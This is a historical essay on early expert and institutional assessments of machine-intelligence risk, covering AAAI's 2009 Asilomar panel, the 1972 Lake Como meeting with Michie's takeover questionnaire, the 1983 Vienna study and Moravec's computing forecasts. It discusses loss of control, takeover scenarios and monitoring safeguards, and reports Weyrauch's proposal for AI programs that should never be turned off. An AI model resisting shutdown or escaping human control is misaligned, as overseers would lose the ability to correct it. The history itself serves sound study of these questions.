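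In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had chosen the same site mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, but also for its symbolism. They then stressed that the biologists had met soon after a moratorium on their own experiments and urgently needed to deal with a new ability, while the AI researchers saw no comparable emergency in their laboratories. Some of the AI researchers thought the urgency was coming from non-experts, who had been reading about the singularity and would soon be able to watch a film about it. Reassurance was a natural remedy for members who saw the public's anxiety as the problem.

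Panel members disagreed more than the summary suggests. McAllester chaired the group on the intelligence explosion but did not share its scepticism, which the interim report did not show. When someone later asked him by email about sharing the scientists' reasons, he replied that many people had supported the wording. But he personally thought that people should not dismiss the possibility of "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades", and he said he was trying as hard as he could to make it happen. Horvitz told a radio interviewer that there had been a mix of views and that he had mixed feelings himself. If AAAI had let members record their dissent, as the review led by Bengio later did, it might have published a sceptical majority view and a minority view held by at least one of its own chairs.

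No final report seems to have appeared. The interim report describes the final report as not yet issued, and AAAI's page on the study has only the chairs' report and slides from a briefing. That briefing lasted an hour at an AI conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to the programme in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

The press did not pass on the panel's reassurance either. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article of 25 July headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Two days later, *New Scientist* asked what was the worst that could happen. A panel that wanted to calm people had given journalists a respectable reason to write about the danger. This slightly supports the view that a host creates concern, whatever its experts conclude. But headlines are weak evidence, and there is no sign that any government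 acted on them.

### Selman's account of how opinion changed

About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the members had found them "too alarmist". Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

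The main reason he gave was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For more than fifty years, researchers had developed methods of reasoning and planning that assumed something else would describe the surroundings. Nothing could do so reliably, so the methods had little to work on. Now researchers could connect these methods to systems that recognised what was in front of them.

Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which uses large networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then. Selman noted that researchers had not predicted this success and that many had given up on such networks. He also mentioned unprecedented commercial investment in the field.

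In this account, researchers changed their minds because machines did things the field had failed to achieve for decades, not because of the panel or any other review of the evidence. Most of those results came after 2010, so the counterfactual cannot include them, and it would be unfair to blame the panel for not foreseeing them. But they show what kind of evidence moved these experts, and a host in 2005 could not have supplied it. Selman's "good fraction" is an impression rather than a count, but he had chaired the sceptical panel and had no obvious motive to exaggerate how far its conclusions had fallen out of favour.

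Experts could easily disagree about such evidence, as one result from before 2010 shows. Nilsson counted the driverless car's 132 miles through the desert as one of the really hard steps toward machine intelligence. Selman cited the same car as a machine that "drove around 'blind'". An assessment panel in 2006 would probably have included people of both opinions, and the race would not have settled their disagreement.

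Researchers still did not agree on what to do. Selman pointed out that recombinant DNA experiments could have harmed the scientists themselves and the population around them, and that physical containment removed much of the risk. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that techniques with ordinary uses, such as face recognition, would be much harder to restrict. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either by proving that their behaviour would stay within certain limits or by having separate programs monitor them. This was close to the verification research the panel had recommended.

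By 2016 AAAI's annual conference included a workshop on AI, ethics and safety. *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016) describes Toby Walsh's "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen" as perhaps the most contested talk. Seven years earlier, most of the panel would apparently have agreed with Walsh's title. The workshop is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, because a safety workshop attracts people who already care about the subject. But it shows that the society's earlier dismissal had not settled the question.

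### Self-replicating machines in the nanotechnology report of 2004

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, also raised fears of machines escaping control. In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler wrote about tiny machines that could copy themselves, and people came to worry that runaway copies would consume everything around them and leave only "grey goo".

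In 2003 the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to find out what issues nanotechnology raised for society. Corporate Watch (2004), which campaigns against corporate power, claimed he had already declared there were none. It believed he wanted eminent scientists to "park" the controversy.

The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) describes a workshop the two academies held that autumn. Many participants thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible. But some of the experts were concerned that nanotubes and other extremely small particles might harm people in unpredictable ways.

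The final report made those particles a priority. According to the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the academies called for immediate research on the particles' effects on health and the environment, regulation to control exposure, and public debate about how the technology should develop. Corporate Watch concluded that the minister's plan had backfired and that the report had vindicated the critics. As a campaign group, it had an interest in that conclusion, but the call for regulation gives it some support. Five years later, the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009) collected scientists' reflections on the report, so people in the field still thought it worth discussing.

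Drexler himself complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted people from more serious issues. He and Chris Phoenix had concluded that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building anything like a runaway replicator, because machines that do not copy themselves could make things more simply.

The nanotechnology study suggests, again by inference, that experts assessing machine intelligence would have kept the risks they knew how to study and set aside the frightening scenario. The AAAI panel did much the same when it recommended work on privacy, security and legal liability and told the public not to worry about an intelligence explosion.

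However, the grounds for dismissing concern were much weaker for machines than for nanorobots. The nanotechnology experts could appeal to physics, but the AAAI panel could appeal only to slow progress, since human brains already show that matter can be intelligent. Drexler's argument about incentives doesn't apply to machines either, because companies and governments were already paying for more capable ones. An assessment of machine intelligence could therefore have reached the same conclusion as the nanotechnology report with a weaker case for it.

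### Could a better assessment have reached another conclusion?

AAAI drew its panel almost entirely from AI research, so the members were judging the dangers of their own field, which had suffered for decades because of its bold forecasts. A panel with as many outsiders as the 1985 Villach conference might have been less reassured.

Lighthill's example suggests that outsiders can't be relied on to take bold claims more seriously than specialists do. He was an outsider who was more dismissive than many of the researchers he consulted. The bold forecasts he rejected in 1972 came from some people inside the field, whereas in 2009 the bold claims came from outside and the field's leaders rejected them. Outsiders at Asilomar, unlike those at Villach, would mostly have heard from the specialists that there was little to fear.

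The right outsiders could still have asked the sceptics for probabilities. The AAAI panel described the radical outcomes as having a "low likelihood", but Horvitz and Selman gave no number or time period. Someone who worked on nuclear reactor safety would probably have asked how low. A one per cent chance of a catastrophe within fifty years is low, but few governments would accept that risk from a power station. Yudkowsky and colleagues based their case on this kind of reasoning in 2010, and nothing in the interim report answers it. If a host had asked its experts for probabilities as well as their general opinion, it might have received a sceptical report that was still rather disturbing.

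Repeated assessments could also have helped. The advice from Villach grew bolder between 1980 and 1985, whereas AAAI's study ended with its interim report. The society did commission another presidential panel, led by its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, which reported in March 2025. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), it covered 17 topics, and some of its members later held a video discussion about artificial general intelligence, or AI at about the human level. A gap of sixteen years is too long for one panel to correct another in time to be useful.

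Repeated assessments can report a change in expert opinion only after it has happened. If AAAI had repeated its study after five years, the new panel would have met after 2010, at about the time Selman noticed the change in opinion. If another host had reached its second assessment by 2008, it would probably have consulted much the same researchers as AAAI's real panel, which started work that year. There is no reason to think they would have been more worried if a different organisation had invited them.

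A host also has less reason to repeat an assessment that found little to worry about. The scientists at Villach in 1980 left convinced that the problem was serious, but an agency whose experts reported that an intelligence explosion was unlikely would have struggled to ask its governing board for money to check again in five years. The host would have needed to promise a second assessment before it saw the results of the first.

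The last reply is that even sceptics can set a research agenda, and the interim report contains the beginnings of one. Verifying what complex systems will do and properly defining "intelligence explosion" would both have been useful whether or not anyone believed in such an explosion. Researchers could have taken up either without risking their reputations, because a panel of their most respected colleagues had asked for it.

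AAAI does not seem to have turned these suggestions into a research programme. About five years later, Selman was still describing safeguards and verification as interesting opportunities. A research council or a UN agency with a budget could have offered grants, as governments can do after a report like the one on nanoparticles. If the assessment had come early enough in the decade, these grants might have produced a small community of researchers by 2010. They would have worked on reliable software rather than on machines that outgrow human control, but some might have moved to the second subject.

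On balance, official sponsorship seems to remove the stigma from the parts of a subject that experts already consider manageable, and to confirm it for the rest. The nanotechnology academies made it respectable to worry about small particles, but the experts at their workshop did not do the same for worries about nanorobots. AAAI made some progress by making it acceptable for leading researchers to spend a weekend discussing loss of control, but then advised them to reassure the public. The host's purpose also matters. Lighthill was writing for a council that had to decide whom to fund, so inflated forecasts could only count against the people who made them. An agency responsible for safety might have treated the same forecasts as a reason to investigate further.

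A host in the 2000s would therefore more likely have confirmed the stigma around machine-intelligence risk than removed it. The harm might not have lasted, since many researchers changed their minds within about five years despite AAAI's dismissal. But if a government official in 2006 had wondered whether to take Bostrom seriously, a sceptical report from a respected international body would probably have persuaded them not to.

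The case is weaker for the 1970s. Letters to Lighthill show that some able and respected researchers then expected machines to surpass people within thirty years. A host that invited the leading experts of 1972 would have found them much more divided than the Asilomar panel.

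## What two early international meetings on machine intelligence did

In June 1972, ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, a conference centre in Bellagio on Lake Como, discussing the threats that machines as intelligent as people might pose to humanity. Most of them were leading AI researchers. Eleven years later, a researcher in Vienna invited AI specialists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to assess the effects of their field.

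A sponsor paid for each meeting, invitations went to several countries, and both meetings left a written record, so there is less need to guess how experts of the 1970s and 1980s would have behaved. They are only a partial test of the host imagined here, because no UN agency or scientific union backed them and both were far smaller than Villach.

### Michie's plan and the Rockefeller Foundation's money

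Donald Michie organised the Italian meeting. He had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the war, where he and Good became close friends, and later worked in genetics. By 1972 he was running a department of machine intelligence he had helped found at Edinburgh University. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from Michie's papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that paid for it.

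Michie first approached the foundation in August 1970. By April 1971 he was planning to discuss "some very startling social repercussions", including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. He wanted to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker".

The foundation consulted outside experts. To show them what he had in mind, Michie supplied a paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh. Gregory argued that inventions often have important effects that begin where nobody is looking. He gave the example of horse-drawn buses, which had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where the residents fell ill. Jacob Bronowski, one of the experts, replied that a conference on the same theme and of the same standard certainly deserved support.

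A respected sponsor was willing to back a discussion of the dangers of AI in the early 1970s on the basis of one good paper and some letters. This counts against the idea that the subject was too strange for any serious organisation to support. But the arrangements took nearly two years, and the foundation provided a villa and money but no mandate. Michie chose the topic, the reading and the guests.

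Michie's reading list included Good's article on the first ultraintelligent machine, so the argument for an intelligence explosion reached a group of AI researchers through a sponsored international meeting as early as 1972. He also chose an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, who objected to the habit of relying on computer scientists to protect society from computers. Two other papers were technical and did not mention social effects. Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* was not on the list. Powell thinks the selection shows how little Michie drew on the existing debate outside his own circle.

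### Who came to Lake Como

The expert speakers from universities included Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Those from industry included Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric.

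Several of them had government experience and would have known whom to call if the group had wanted to alert officials. Taylor had spent five years at ARPA, the Pentagon agency that was funding RAND's climate model around this time. Green had experience at the Defense Department, and Ito at Japan's trade ministry.

Michie invited the tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, as a "lay assessor". Balfour was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in machine intelligence. Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist married to the organiser, also travelled to Italy. Her husband insisted she was a genuine member of the conference, but William Olson, who ran the villa, counted her among the participants' wives. Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

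Good was not one of the ten, and Gregory did not travel to Italy. Nilsson was invited but could not attend. Olson, who watched the group for a week, thought it badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

The panel's only outsider was a banker, who told Michie he was unsure whether the time was right for such an exercise. The panel had nobody like the engineers and biologists who came to Villach in 1985.

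### The dangers they listed

Green's outline shows that the group discussed "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems". The group also feared that people would lose freedom as they handed decisions over to machines, and that automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. The outline also lists the use of intelligent machines by political megalomaniacs, and by democracies to watch, persuade or coerce their citizens. The last danger on the list was "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Governments began to compete in this way about ten years later, with the national AI programmes of the 1980s.

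The participants had fewer ideas about what to do. They suggested that states might monitor and control access to large databases to keep them away from would-be dictators. They also proposed more research on programs that could understand other programs, to guard against the loss of control. They considered that people might merge with intelligent computer systems into "mixed societies", but could not agree whether that would be good or bad.

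The loss of control on this list is closer to Wiener's warning than to Good's. People lose control because they no longer understand what they have built, which can happen without a machine more intelligent than they are. The group did consider machines taking over, because Michie had asked each of them about it in writing, but Green's list of risks, as Powell reports it, does not mention an intelligence explosion. The outline only lists topics, so it also doesn't show how seriously any one participant took them.

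Even so, the meeting shows that AI researchers in 1972 could produce a respectable list of dangers in a few days, without years of preliminary study or a consensus about when intelligent machines would arrive. An international body could have published such a list as its first report.

### Why the group thought it was too early

The participants signed a short conclusion for the foundation. They acknowledged that computing and automation already had wide-ranging and increasingly important social consequences. But they recommended no action, because machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree".

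Balfour expressed doubts about the timing in a letter that month, and Olson reported similar doubts among the others. McCarthy is supposed to have been the bluntest, saying it was "too early to speculate", but the evidence for that remark is weak. Powell takes it from a passage in a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, and corrects the passage's claim that McCarthy had refused to attend.

Powell calls the group's claim disingenuous, because its members had just spent days speculating. She offers two explanations. McCarthy expected AI to help solve the problems it caused. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, he predicted that it would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they could in 1972. Anyone who believed this had little reason to act before such machines existed.

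Michie's reasons were more practical. He was defending his department's grants, and a conference devoted entirely to the dangers of AI would have been awkward for him. Lighthill submitted his report on British AI research in 1972, and by the time Michie set the final agenda, Michie knew the report would direct money away from work like his. In February he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". During the preparations, the word "responsibility" disappeared from the conference's title, which became "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The participants' task grew to include benefits as well as threats, and Green's outline gives the two roughly equal space.

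This explains Michie's caution better than his guests' caution. Six of the ten worked for American universities or companies and one for a Japanese firm, so a British research council had little power over them. Powell points out that American support for basic research was shrinking too, but she thinks more research is needed to say how money and optimism affected each person.

"Disingenuous" may also be too harsh. Someone who expects human-level machines in fifty years can list the ways they might go wrong and still honestly doubt that anyone can design useful safeguards yet. The scientists at Villach in 1980 took a similar position on emissions.

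The result does not fit the view that a host would have endorsed the sceptics. The AAAI panel of 2009 wanted to tell the public that losing control of machines was unlikely. The participants at Villa Serbelloni told their sponsor that the consequences of their field were important, but postponed deciding what to do about them. A minister might have ignored either message, but the host would at least have had a reason to return to the postponed question.

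### A survey of 67 computer scientists

Michie gave every participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would be about as intelligent as adult humans and when the research would bring significant benefits to industry. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would wither, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

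Michie could have compared the two copies to see whether five days of discussion had made anyone more worried. That would have been a very direct test of the claim that a host creates concern. Powell describes the questions but not the participants' answers.

Michie then sent the questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists and published the results in *Nature* in 1973. About half of those who answered the question about a takeover thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Respondents' estimates of when machines would reach human level varied widely.

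If about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial, then at least about a quarter of those who answered saw a substantial risk of machines taking over human affairs. That is a remarkably large share for 1973, when only a handful of people had published warnings. Some researchers who had published nothing on the subject were therefore privately worried, or at least willing to say so on a questionnaire. A host that invited them to speak might have found more allies for Good than the published literature suggests.

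Even without a consensus, an assessment body could also have used the survey to tell governments that the specialists disagreed and that many of them thought the danger was real.

The questionnaire is limited evidence because Michie chose the recipients and, judging by Powell's description, did not define a takeover, ask for a probability, or ask how soon it might happen. Respondents could have called the risk substantial because the harm would be enormous, even if they thought it very unlikely or very distant. People also answer such questions quickly, and some who were worried might have changed their minds after a day talking with McCarthy. Michie recognised the study's limitations and hoped to find a more objective way to make such predictions.

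### Michie's attempts to hold a second meeting

In 1973 Michie asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence. He planned to consult the Serbelloni group again, along with expert witnesses on education and politics, subjects he admitted the group had treated only "superficially". Balfour warned him that the other members showed rather little support for the idea.

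Michie then tried to hold a second conference at Spetsai, in Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants. His correspondence with Balfour shows his frustration with his fellow researchers, and he began to look for what he called "broadening influences". He invited Michael Hurst, who taught history and politics at Oxford, and considered him as the author of a possible book. He also invited Shirley Williams, a Labour politician who joined the British cabinet in 1974. If the conference had taken place and Williams had accepted, a government minister would have heard AI researchers discuss the dangers of their work in the mid-1970s.

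In 1977 he raised the subject again at a workshop on machine intelligence in Leningrad. He told Balfour that it was important for East and West to work together on "neutral soil". He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover the social aspects of AI.

These attempts are the best evidence from the 1970s that a permanent host would have made a difference. Michie had a subject, a list of dangers, a survey and a guest list that included cabinet members, but each year he had to start again by writing letters to ask for money. An agency with a small budget and a secretary could have held the Spetsai meeting, just as the organizations that hosted the climate meetings kept bringing scientists back to Villach.

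Most of the Serbelloni group had also lost interest, so money was not the only obstacle. Attitudes among AI researchers then hardened. In 1976 Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which condemned his colleagues for failing to question their effect on humanity and called them the "artificial intelligentsia". Many of the men who had met on Lake Como became his outspoken critics. Michie wrote in a review that committed scientists would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". If the group had met again that year, its members would probably have defended AI and been much less inclined to add to their list of dangers. The extra meetings might therefore have produced a more reassuring report than the first one.

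### The study near Vienna

By the early 1980s Trappl had become "more and more troubled" about the possible effects of AI research, including his own. A growing number of his colleagues were taking jobs with defence agencies. Some wondered whether they were uncomfortably close to the position of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Trappl thought the subject needed more systematic attention than it got at occasional gatherings during conferences.

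He took the idea to Austria's science ministry. The minister, Heinz Fischer, authorised a grant to the Austrian Society for Cybernetic Studies for a study of how to avoid potential damage from AI and encourage socially helpful and economically useful research. This was a modest exception to the idea that governments would avoid questioning a technology they wanted, since Austria was prepared to fund a study of harm from AI while other governments were spending heavily to develop it. But Fischer was also keenly interested in Austrian AI research, and a study that promised to encourage such research posed little threat to it.

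The society's partner was the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna. Scientific organisations from the Soviet bloc and the West had founded it in 1972 to work together on problems both sides faced. Its members were bodies such as national academies of science, which got much of their money from governments. States themselves were not members, so the institute was not strictly intergovernmental, and in that respect it was more like ICSU than the IPCC.

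IIASA was unusually well suited to the purpose because its membership allowed it to invite American and Soviet specialists to the same meeting at the height of the Cold War, on the kind of neutral ground Michie had wanted. But nobody had given it a mandate to monitor AI. Trappl and Vasko (1983), in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the project as going beyond the institute's duty to pass useful knowledge to its members. The institute printed a notice on the papers saying that they had received only limited review and did not necessarily represent its views.

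Twelve researchers from nine countries were invited to the meeting, held on 15–17 August 1983. Four worked in the United States, and the others came one each from Britain, Italy, West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Japan and the Soviet Union. Eight position papers were ready for the meeting, including one by Friedhart Klix of East Germany. The book that followed also has eight pieces, with a lecture by the American Michael Arbib in place of Klix's paper. Neither collection has a paper by the invited Soviet researcher, D. A. Pospelov.

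Trappl invited only people who worked in AI. He knew he was "running the risk of overspecialization and omissions", but he wanted participants to have enough knowledge in common for a detailed discussion. He planned to correct the imbalance at a second stage.

He also sent out the questions in advance. He asked the authors to describe the main research areas of the next ten years, the results they expected, and the likely effects on science, technology, society and the economy. They could then speculate about the longer term, and finally name the areas of AI research they would most support. He did not ask whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, or what research the authors would rather not see. Most of them also did not expect human-level AI within ten years. Michie had asked his colleagues directly about a takeover and got a divided answer, but the questions for the Vienna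 study made it easy for the authors to leave the subject out.

### What the authors wrote about machines surpassing people

Several of them expected machines to become more capable than people. Nilsson wrote that many AI scientists thought it inevitable that AI would equal and surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". He based his paper on that prospect, but the paper was about jobs. He expected machines to do most of the world's work cheaply, and wanted people to live on dividends from shares in automated companies rather than on wages. He called the machines "mechanical slaves" and did not consider whether they might stop obeying.

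Nilsson's paper contains a good reply to the claim that it was too early to worry about the transition. He wrote that technical change was accelerating while social and economic change was extremely slow, and that intellectuals alone would need five to ten years of argument before voters could consider any new system. He concluded that people should start at once. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to losing control of machines, but Nilsson applied it only to income.

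Roger Schank and Stephen Slade, of Yale, noted that many people in AI believed computers could become far more intelligent than people. Schank and Slade considered this debatable, but they thought that a program might win a Nobel prize in the next century and that governments would use AI to prepare their budgets. They predicted that in a hundred years there would be robots that understood speech and recited Shakespeare, and that these robots would be "our servants."

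Trappl asked how people's view of themselves would change when they met "a superior intelligence". He treated this as a question about culture, and wondered whether people would take up "mental jogging" to stay fit. His introduction to AI for general readers describes Richard Weyrauch's proposal for "computer individuals", programs that would learn from experience as humans do and that people should never turn off. Trappl presents the proposal as a promising direction for research, though a reader who knew Good's article might have questioned the condition that the programs never be turned off.

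Boden came closest to discussing a machine that no longer cared about people when she criticized a prediction that a senior computer scientist at MIT had made on BBC television. The scientist had said that super-intelligent machines would take over the important problems, find human conversation as boring as people would find that of talking chimpanzees, and leave humanity to play. Boden, who would sit on the AAAI panel a quarter of a century later, considered such talk misleading and socially dangerous, partly because it hid human responsibility for what machines do. A person, she argued, writes every program. That is a fair point about the computers of 1983, but it doesn't answer Wiener's warning that a machine might go wrong while pursuing the goal people had given it.

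Other authors thought the prospect remote. Ivan Havel, from Prague, doubted that anyone could build an autonomous mind. Stefano Cerri, from Pisa, considered a theory of thought very improbable within the next few centuries. Makoto Nagao, from Kyoto, expected robots to start with simple jobs and believed there was still time to discuss how best to use them. Tibor Vámos, from Budapest, began by asking for a less "gorgeous" name than artificial intelligence, which he said encouraged science-fiction expectations and attracted charlatans. Nilsson's fifty years and Cerri's centuries differ about as widely as the answers to Michie's survey.

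In their papers, Arbib, Boden, Cerri, Havel, Nagao, Nilsson, and Schank and Slade did not discuss machines escaping human control, and neither did Trappl in his overview. The nearest passages are about programs that nobody fully understands. Trappl warned that it was almost impossible to remove every error from complicated military software, and that soldiers would have too little time to correct its mistakes in battle. Boden worried that even computer scientists would not know how an old system worked once its programmers had retired or died. Both meetings discussed the danger that people might rely on machines they could not understand, as the AAAI panel did again in 2009.

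Trappl did think AI could help to prevent a catastrophe. He proposed that American and Soviet researchers jointly write a program to translate between Russian and English, in part to avoid misunderstandings on the hot line between their governments. He also wanted them to build a joint model of how each side saw the world, and a system that would study past crises and advise on how to keep the next one from leading to war. He admitted that the last idea was naive, but asked whether it would not be worth the price of a single missile. The proposals suggest that in the 1980s two rival governments might have looked to an international body on AI for help with the danger of nuclear war, which already frightened them.

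The book was meant to be "the first stage in an iterative process" of detecting and assessing AI's effects, and Trappl planned a second conference with sociologists, political scientists and decision makers. The book, dated 1986, appeared before that conference was due, so it does not record whether the conference took place or whether any government responded.

### Comparison with Villach in 1985

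| | Villa Serbelloni, 1972 | Near Vienna, 1983 | Villach, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose idea | Michie's | Trappl's | WMO, UNEP and ICSU, as part of a series |
| Sponsor | Rockefeller Foundation | Austrian science ministry, with IIASA as co-organiser | The three hosts |
| Participants | Nine men from AI and computing, and a banker | Invitations to twelve AI researchers in nine countries | 89 people from 29 countries, from climate research and other fields |
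| Preparation | A reading list and a questionnaire | Position papers on set questions | A long scientific study, paid for mostly by UNEP |
| Result | A signed statement that recommended no action | Separate papers and a personal overview | Shared conclusions, with advice to governments |
| Follow-up | Michie's failed attempts to meet again | A book, and plans for a second conference | An advisory group, policy workshops and the Toronto conference |

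The Vienna study was set up more like Villach, with government money, an international institute, authors from both blocs and a plan to meet again. Yet the smaller, less formal group in Italy came closer to the subject of machine-intelligence risk, because Michie had read Good and asked about a takeover. The organiser's questions mattered more than the host's standing. At Villach the hosts asked for policy advice and got it. IIASA and the Austrian ministry could have had an opinion on machines that surpass people from some of the best-informed researchers in the world if anyone had asked for one.

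Both AI meetings also began with a single worried researcher, who then looked for a sponsor. The concern came before the sponsor, which is the reverse of what the first of the four views predicts. The sponsors gave the concern a few days of serious discussion, but there is no evidence that they spread it to anyone who did not already have it. The two copies of Michie's questionnaire might have provided such evidence.

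The Villa Serbelloni meeting resembled the 1980 Villach meeting more than the 1985 one. At both Villa Serbelloni and the 1980 meeting, a first international group decided that its problem was important, thought it too soon for measures against it, and attracted little outside attention. By 1985, though, climate scientists had a new estimate that the danger would arrive decades sooner than previously thought.

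Michie had no such estimate to offer in Spetsai. He had written in *Nature* of the need to find "some objective basis" for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, but he had only a graph of his colleagues' guesses.

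## Whether the lack of a measured trend would have been decisive

By the 1985 Villach conference, climate scientists had more than 25 years of regular measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, which was better evidence than a graph of guesses. There seems to have been no comparable record for machine intelligence, and two of the four answers depend heavily on that difference. Experts could hardly agree about a danger they could not measure, and sceptics could say that nothing was visibly getting worse.

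Computing had a measured trend before 2010, and it was longer and far steeper than the one for carbon dioxide. But nobody had a reliable way to predict from it what machines would soon be able to do.

### Cause, model and effect

The Stockholm study behind the Villach conference began with a measured cause of climate change, the rise in carbon dioxide. According to Franz, it reported an increase from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 343 in 1984, or about 9 per cent. Scientists also knew how much carbon dioxide people released by burning fuel and changing land use, so they could link the rise to human activity.

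They also had a physical model linking the cause to harm. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and the range of warming that atmospheric simulations predicted for a doubling of the gas had hardly changed since 1979. The study compared the expected warming with the difference between the last ice age and the present climate, which gave planners a rough idea of the kind of change to expect. The link from temperature to damage was less certain, because the study lacked data on how farms and forests at different latitudes would respond.

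The participants at Villach had no observed effect that they could rigorously attribute to greenhouse gases, and no proof that the harm had begun. They raised the possibility of a treaty because they had a measured cause and a model.

Governments also had an accepted model but no visible effect when they signed the ozone convention in 1985. With cholera in 1851, they had visible deaths but no accepted model. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these an accepted model seems to have mattered more than a visible effect.

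Before 2010, people could measure the growth of computing power, a possible cause of advanced machine intelligence. They had not observed the effect, since no machine had surpassed people in general ability, let alone escaped their control. Whether there was a model of the risk depends on how strictly one defines a model. Good had explained why one improvement might lead to another, and Yudkowsky had explained why a very capable machine might harm people without hating them. Both described a cause and its consequence, but neither could say how much computing power a machine would need before it could improve its own design.

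### Moravec's comparisons of computers with brains

As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple vision. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) tried to quantify the shortfall, estimating that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations a second, each to an image of a million points. The laboratory's computer would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow.

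Moravec concluded that computers were roughly a million times less powerful than brains. He blamed this gap for AI's disappointing progress and thought electronics could close it within a decade. He compared AI researchers to the early inventors who tried to fly with feeble engines, and wrote that even a shingle will fly with enough power.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) shows how little his colleagues agreed. The comments are unsigned but probably by John McCarthy, since they come from his computer directory at Stanford. The writer doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough.

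He then suggested a way to test Moravec's claim. By Moravec's own figures, a Stanford computer could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If vision lacked only computing power, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a solution that ran slowly.

Moravec (1998) gave a partial answer in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He pointed to programs that could find objects in a cluttered scene after about an hour on a slow machine, and said that much more elaborate experiments would need more memory than researchers had and more time than their careers allowed. This is reasonable, because people rarely develop a program by trial and error when each trial takes days. But an international panel that asked in 1976 whether more computing would bring more intelligence could have received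 opposite answers from a student and his adviser.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how his own forecasts had changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed to match a brain | Computer he had in mind | When it might exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built by a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme | In about ten years |
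| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | The 2020s, or about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's power grew a hundredfold, and his predicted date slipped by more than forty years. An official who had read the 1974 forecast would have had good reason to distrust the next one. But computing had not slowed down. The date moved partly because nobody would pay for an Apollo project and partly because Moravec later asked a different question, when the machine would be cheap. Engineers and planners at an assessment would have found the later forecasts firmer than Vinge's prediction, since they could check the arithmetic and dispute the assumptions.

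Moravec's 1998 article also has a long series of data, plotting how much computing $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. The amount grew a thousandfold by 1940 and another millionfold by 1980. After the war it doubled about every two years, then every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s apparently every 12 months. Engineers already knew a similar pattern, Moore's law, in which the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The electronics industry was planning around a trend in computing, so a host did not need to commission work to measure one.

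Evidence of what the extra computing could do was scarcer, but Moravec collected some. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. At 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line, and at 100, a van could follow a road over long distances. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with specialised chips that Moravec rated as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, compared with his estimate of 100 million for the whole brain.

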